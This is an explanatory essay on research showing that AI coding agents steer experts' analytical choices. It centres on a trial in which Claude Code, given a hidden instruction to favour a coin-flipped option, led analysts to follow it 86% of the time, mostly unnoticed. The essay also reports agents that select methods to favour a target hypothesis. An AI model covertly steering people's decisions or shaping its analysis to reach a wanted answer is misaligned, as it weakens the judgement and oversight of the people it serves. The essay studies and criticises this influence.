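Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own answer before seeing the machine's, regularly do the work without AI, and take turns at supervising. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. An organisation could use this to measure how often supervisors reject bad work and to spot a decline early. The planted errors can only be ones that people already agree are errors, such as a wrong total or a missing file.

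## What happens to reliance when a decision has no right answer?

A supervisor can catch every wrong total in a report and still sign a conclusion that depends on the machine's priorities. Suppose that a farming cooperative wants to know whether to offer an advice service to all its members, and will go ahead if the service raises output by at least 3.5%. It has 90 small farms, which would gain 5%, and 10 large farms, which would gain only 1% but grow 60% of the crop. (These figures are invented.)

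| How the analyst weights the farms | Average gain | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| every farm counts the same | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6% | offer the service |
| farms count by how much they grow | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6% | don't offer it |

Both calculations are correct. The first suits a cooperative that cares about its typical member, and the second suits one that cares about the total crop. If a machine picks the weighting and nobody notices, checking the report won't help, because it contains no error.

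When a decision has no right answer, calibration loses its usual meaning. Measures of appropriate reliance count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that these measures therefore assume somebody knows which advice is right. We can still ask whether the person would have chosen differently if the machine had favoured the other option. If so, the machine's leaning determined the choice. Nobody can observe this for a single decision, since the person makes it only once, but an experiment can measure how often it happens across many people.

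### A coin flip for each decision

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues. The trial tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish cause and effect, who analysed data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

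Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advice service. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that about 40% of members had joined. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and otherwise end it, but hadn't defined productivity.

The analysts had to make four decisions to reach a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured.

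| Decision | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | all equally | by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | by how they changed over time | by their levels, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | those that joined | all members | 81% |

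Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For every analyst, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and a fifth did the same for the final recommendation. A hidden instruction told the agent to raise its view when the work reached the relevant decision and to make the best honest case for it. The agent could not lie, invent data or hide inconvenient results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

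Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so about 50% of the time.

### What the coin makes measurable

To calculate the agent's influence, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared two groups of analysts on each decision:

influence = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B.

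A coin flip determined which agent each person got, so the two groups should have had similar skills, habits and priorities on average. Any difference beyond chance must come from the agent's leaning. The average difference was 72 percentage points, with a plausible range of 60 to 83.

This fits the 86% figure if nobody chose an option just to defy the agent. In that case, the analyst would have taken whichever side the agent took in 72% of decisions and made the same choice regardless in the other 28%. The coin matches the analyst's choice in half of that 28%, which adds 14 points to the 72.

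The method is useful because it measures how much a machine's priorities shape a person's decision without anyone inspecting the priorities of either. An experimenter could give half of a group of soldiers an adviser with a weight of 0.5 on health and the other half an adviser with a weight of 0.7, then send them all to buildings where the chance of a threat is 0.7. If 20% of the first group took armour and 80% of the second did, the choice of adviser would have determined the decision for about 60% of the soldiers. The experimenter would not need to know how much any soldier minded being injured.

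The result is an average, so it can't show which soldiers the adviser swayed. It also measures only the influence of a leaning that the experimenter supplied, on decisions that the experimenter thought to include. It doesn't show what the machine would favour if left alone.

Only some of the leanings in the trial were values in the strict sense. Weighting farms by production reflects a value, because it puts the total crop ahead of the typical member. Choosing between the two ways of comparing farms depends more on beliefs about why some farms joined, which is a question of fact even if the data can't settle it.

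### Influence through the intermediate steps

The agent's leaning had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent was against it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. They also looked at whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support. That effect was 23 points, and chance could explain it too (p = 0.110). A trial with only 50 people could easily miss real effects of this size.

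The analysts had little left to decide when they reached the recommendation, because it depended on whether their estimate cleared the threshold, and the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

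Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code use found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Dividing work this way may not be safe, because in the trial the decisions about how to measure the service largely determined what the analysts told the board to do.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining those decisions, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

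The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it first appears. On the questionnaire, analysts explained why they had chosen one option over the other, and people normally explain a choice by giving reasons, not by naming whoever suggested them. An analyst might have known that an argument came from the agent and found it convincing. Still, someone who read these explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

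Analysts' confidence also did not indicate whether they had followed the agent. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had followed it on all four decisions rated their confidence at 71 on average, and those who had resisted at least once rated theirs at 73.

### Was it wrong to follow the agent?

The analysts can reasonably be defended, because taking a sensible colleague's advice on a matter one has no view about is not a failure of judgement. Both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and many analysts probably had no opinion before it spoke. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that the agent gave its view first in more than three quarters of decisions.

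However, the agent argued equally hard for whichever side a coin flip assigned it, and the analysts mostly accepted its case. If an agent would have argued just as readily for the opposite conclusion, its argument gives the listener little reason to prefer this one. The analysts couldn't allow for this because none of them suspected that the agent's position was assigned. The agent also rarely gave them the opposing case, and in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

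In 38 cases, an analyst had expressed a preference before the agent spoke. The analyst changed sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, compared with 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued for changing two of the plan's decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

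The trial has several weaknesses as a guide to ordinary work. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. They also had no farmers to answer to, which may have made them more willing to defer to the agent. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, although an effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on details of the analysis. More importantly, they told the agent to take sides, so it may have pushed harder than an agent normally would. The trial also didn't include a human colleague who argued equally well, so it can't show whether people defer more to machines than to each other.

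IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is a reason not to assume that experts are immune, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

### Faster work with fewer flaws

The analysts also did better work with the agent, by the usual standards. Another 11 people did the task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know who had used the agent found serious flaws in the methods or code of six of those 11 people, but in only three of the 50 analyses done with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it.

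This comparison is much less secure than the coin flips. According to 新智元, the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their work. With only six out of 11, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Still, the difference is large, and taking the agent away would be an odd response to the trial. On these figures, the agent prevented mistakes that everybody would recognize, while also settling most of the questions on which competent analysts could differ.

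### When every team has the same adviser

The agents in the trial disagreed with one another because coin flips assigned their leanings, but agents don't usually vary like that. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned leaning chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so random choices would match a given combination about 3% of the time.

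IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus if many teams use one model, and could make AI safety reviews less independent. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on a decision. Five separate teams would then all make the same choice about 6% of the time. If all five used an agent with the same leaning, and each had an 86% chance of following it, they would all agree about 47% of the time. A reader would naturally take their agreement as good evidence for the choice, although most of it would come from the agent's leaning.

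An agent's default can also depend on the subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same medical evidence of harm but changed the supposed cause. The agents reached the conclusion the evidence was designed to support in every run about alcohol, but 88 percentage points less often when the cause was a vaccine. An agent may have good reason to doubt that a vaccine is harmful, but someone who reads only the finished analysis can't see that this doubt influenced the choice of variables.

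*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told coding agents to pick, from several defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to a given hypothesis. Different agents did this through different modelling decisions. One turned more often to rules that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant, without having to relax the threshold for either. If each measure has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, and the two are unrelated, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, so the choice of steps can favour one answer even when each step looks respectable.

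### Opinions on contested issues

The farm trial concerned technical choices, but machines can also shift people's views on openly moral questions. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People wrote essays on issues such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. Most didn't notice, and most described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced.

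Here the AI made no sustained argument, so persuasion by good reasons can't be the whole explanation. Older research suggests that people can be swayed without being given reasons. In one study that Requarth cites, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the number they had rolled. In another, a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' property valuations as strongly as it influenced students'. The estate agents largely denied being influenced, though the students admitted it.

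These studies make it more plausible that some of the analysts simply adopted the first position they heard. They don't show how many did, because Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't distinguish between being persuaded and merely going along.

### Remedies, tested and untested

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own, or present the best case for each option. They also want tools that show decision points as the work goes on. The trial did not test any of these ideas.

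Among people who had already expressed a view, the agent's influence was about 54 points (60% minus 6%), compared with 72 points overall. Stating a view first may therefore reduce that influence somewhat, but most of it remained. The difference is uncertain because there were only 38 such cases, and people who volunteer a view probably hold it more firmly than people who have to be asked.

Asking for the analyst's view first may also make the agent a less useful critic. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns that an assistant may adopt its user's way of seeing a problem and play down inconvenient evidence. The analyst would still control the decision, but an agent that has heard their view might simply agree with it. Recording the view where the agent can't see it would avoid this.

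Presenting both cases doesn't have that drawback, but an agent can still make one case more skilfully than the other. The coin-flip method could test this if researchers kept the hidden leanings, required the agent to argue for both options, and measured how far the 72 points fell.

In the autocomplete experiment, neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made any difference. Knowing more about AI does not clearly protect people either. In another study Requarth describes, people with greater AI literacy who used ChatGPT on law school admission questions were more confident in their performance but worse at judging it.

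Giving the agent more precise instructions has better support. In the medical experiment, asking for the total causal effect of the exposure narrowed the gap between alcohol and the vaccine from 88 points to 72, and stronger guidance narrowed it to 54. Precise instructions reduce the machine's discretion before the person sees a recommendation, but they only work if somebody already knows which analysis they want. The agents also worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much clear instructions would reduce deference in a team.

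### Success by whose standard?

The teams in the farm trial mostly succeeded at delivering valid work quickly. The trial couldn't have measured whether they gave the cooperative what it wanted, because the cooperative was fictional and its board had left "productivity" undefined.

The conclusion a person would have reached alone is an unreliable standard for judging a team's success, because it might have contained a serious flaw. People's judgements also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, criticise AI systems for treating scientists' evaluations of ideas as an unchanging gold standard. If an analyst would weight farms equally on Monday and by production on Thursday, the analyst has no settled preference for the agent to override.

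The analyst's preference probably shouldn't decide the matter either. The cooperative's members should decide whether a small farm counts as much as a large one, and neither the analyst nor the agent has special authority over that question. An analyst who is careful to resist the agent may only be replacing the agent's priorities with their own.

A better standard for such work may be that the people who bear the consequences can see which choices the conclusion depends on. Turner wants an analyst to be able to explain before signing how the conclusions might change under alternatives. With an agent, this takes much less work than it used to. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and the agent could run them all. If 15 of them clear the threshold, it hardly matters to the board which one the agent chose. If eight do, the analyst can show the board which decisions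 change the result and ask it to choose. This approach takes more of everyone's time and covers only the decisions that the analyst or the agent recognised as decisions.
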